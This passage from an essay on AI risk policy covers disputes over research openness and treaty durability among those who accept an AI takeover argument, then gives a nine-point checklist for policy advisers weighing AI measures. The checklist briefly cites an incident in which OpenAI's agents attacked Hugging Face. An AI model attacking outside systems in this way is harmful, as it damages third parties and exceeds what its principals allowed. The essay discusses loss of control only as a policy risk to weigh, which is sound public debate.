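People who accept the takeover argument also disagree about whether openness in research helps and how long a treaty would last. One person who commented on the announcement put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the major laboratories continue roughly as they are. He thought the plan too weak and wanted to stop researchers from sharing discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that such secrecy would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter measures if there were enough political support. *Plan A by AI 2040* raises the separate objection that if the treaty collapsed after some years, the race that followed could be faster and more dangerous than if nobody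 had slowed down.

Kokotajlo knows the proposal may fail. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," he told Axios, even if the audience probably won't listen. This is Soares's advice in practice, and one clear advantage is that a legislator who reads the proposal knows what its authors want and which forecast they rely on, so she can decide whether she believes the forecast.

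### A checklist for a policy adviser

An adviser who has to recommend a measure to a divided committee can work through these questions.

1. What exactly does the measure require, of whom and by when?
2. Which premises does it need? Cross out those that some members reject, and check whether the same measure still follows. If only a weaker one does, tell the committee.
3. Would it help against an amateur who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon? Would it have helped when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face? A measure that fails one of these tests may still be worth having, but it needs a companion.
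4. Could it make another danger worse? Ask this especially about open models, published incident reports and anything that leaves powerful AI in very few hands.
5. How much would it reduce the expected loss, and at what cost? If the probabilities are disputed, work out the probability at which the measure stops being worthwhile, and find out which members are above it.
6. Can the government reverse the decision? It can repeal a reporting rule, but nobody can recall published weights.
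7. What evidence would justify a stronger measure or a weaker one, and who outside the companies would see it first?
8. What worries the measure's main supporters most? Ask them directly, and ask whether they would still want it if that worry turned out to be mistaken.
9. Which reasons has the adviser's own memo left out? If a member would change her vote on learning them, they belong in the memo.
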